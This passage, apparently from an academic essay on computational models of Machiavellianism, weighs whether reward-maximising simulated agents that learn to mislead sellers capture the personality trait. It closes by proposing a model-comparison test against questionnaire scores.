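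Modellers can reply that a model may reproduce Machiavellian behaviour without reproducing the personality behind it. Alon and colleagues follow the "reward is enough" tradition, which holds that complex social behaviour can come from maximising reward without the designer building it in. Their simulated buyer hides its preferences because that lowers the price, and a person might do the same without being cold or cynical. Knowing what someone stands to gain may be enough to predict when they will mislead a seller.

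Results from trust games partly support this reply. Antisocial people return more when others can punish them, as selfish calculation predicts. But high scorers returned 427 forints in a game where selfish calculation predicts they would return nothing. The reply also works better for Alon than for Clempner. Alon aims to explain how deception arises, while Clempner claims to represent a personality trait, so he needs evidence that his players behave like people who have it.

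Researchers could test whether Machiavellianism is more than selfishness by fitting two models to the same people's choices. The first would include only the money each person could win. The second would add a penalty for misleading others and a starting belief about how trustworthy other people are. If Machiavellianism is more than selfishness, the second model should predict the choices better, and each person's estimated penalty and belief should vary with their score on a Machiavellianism questionnaire.
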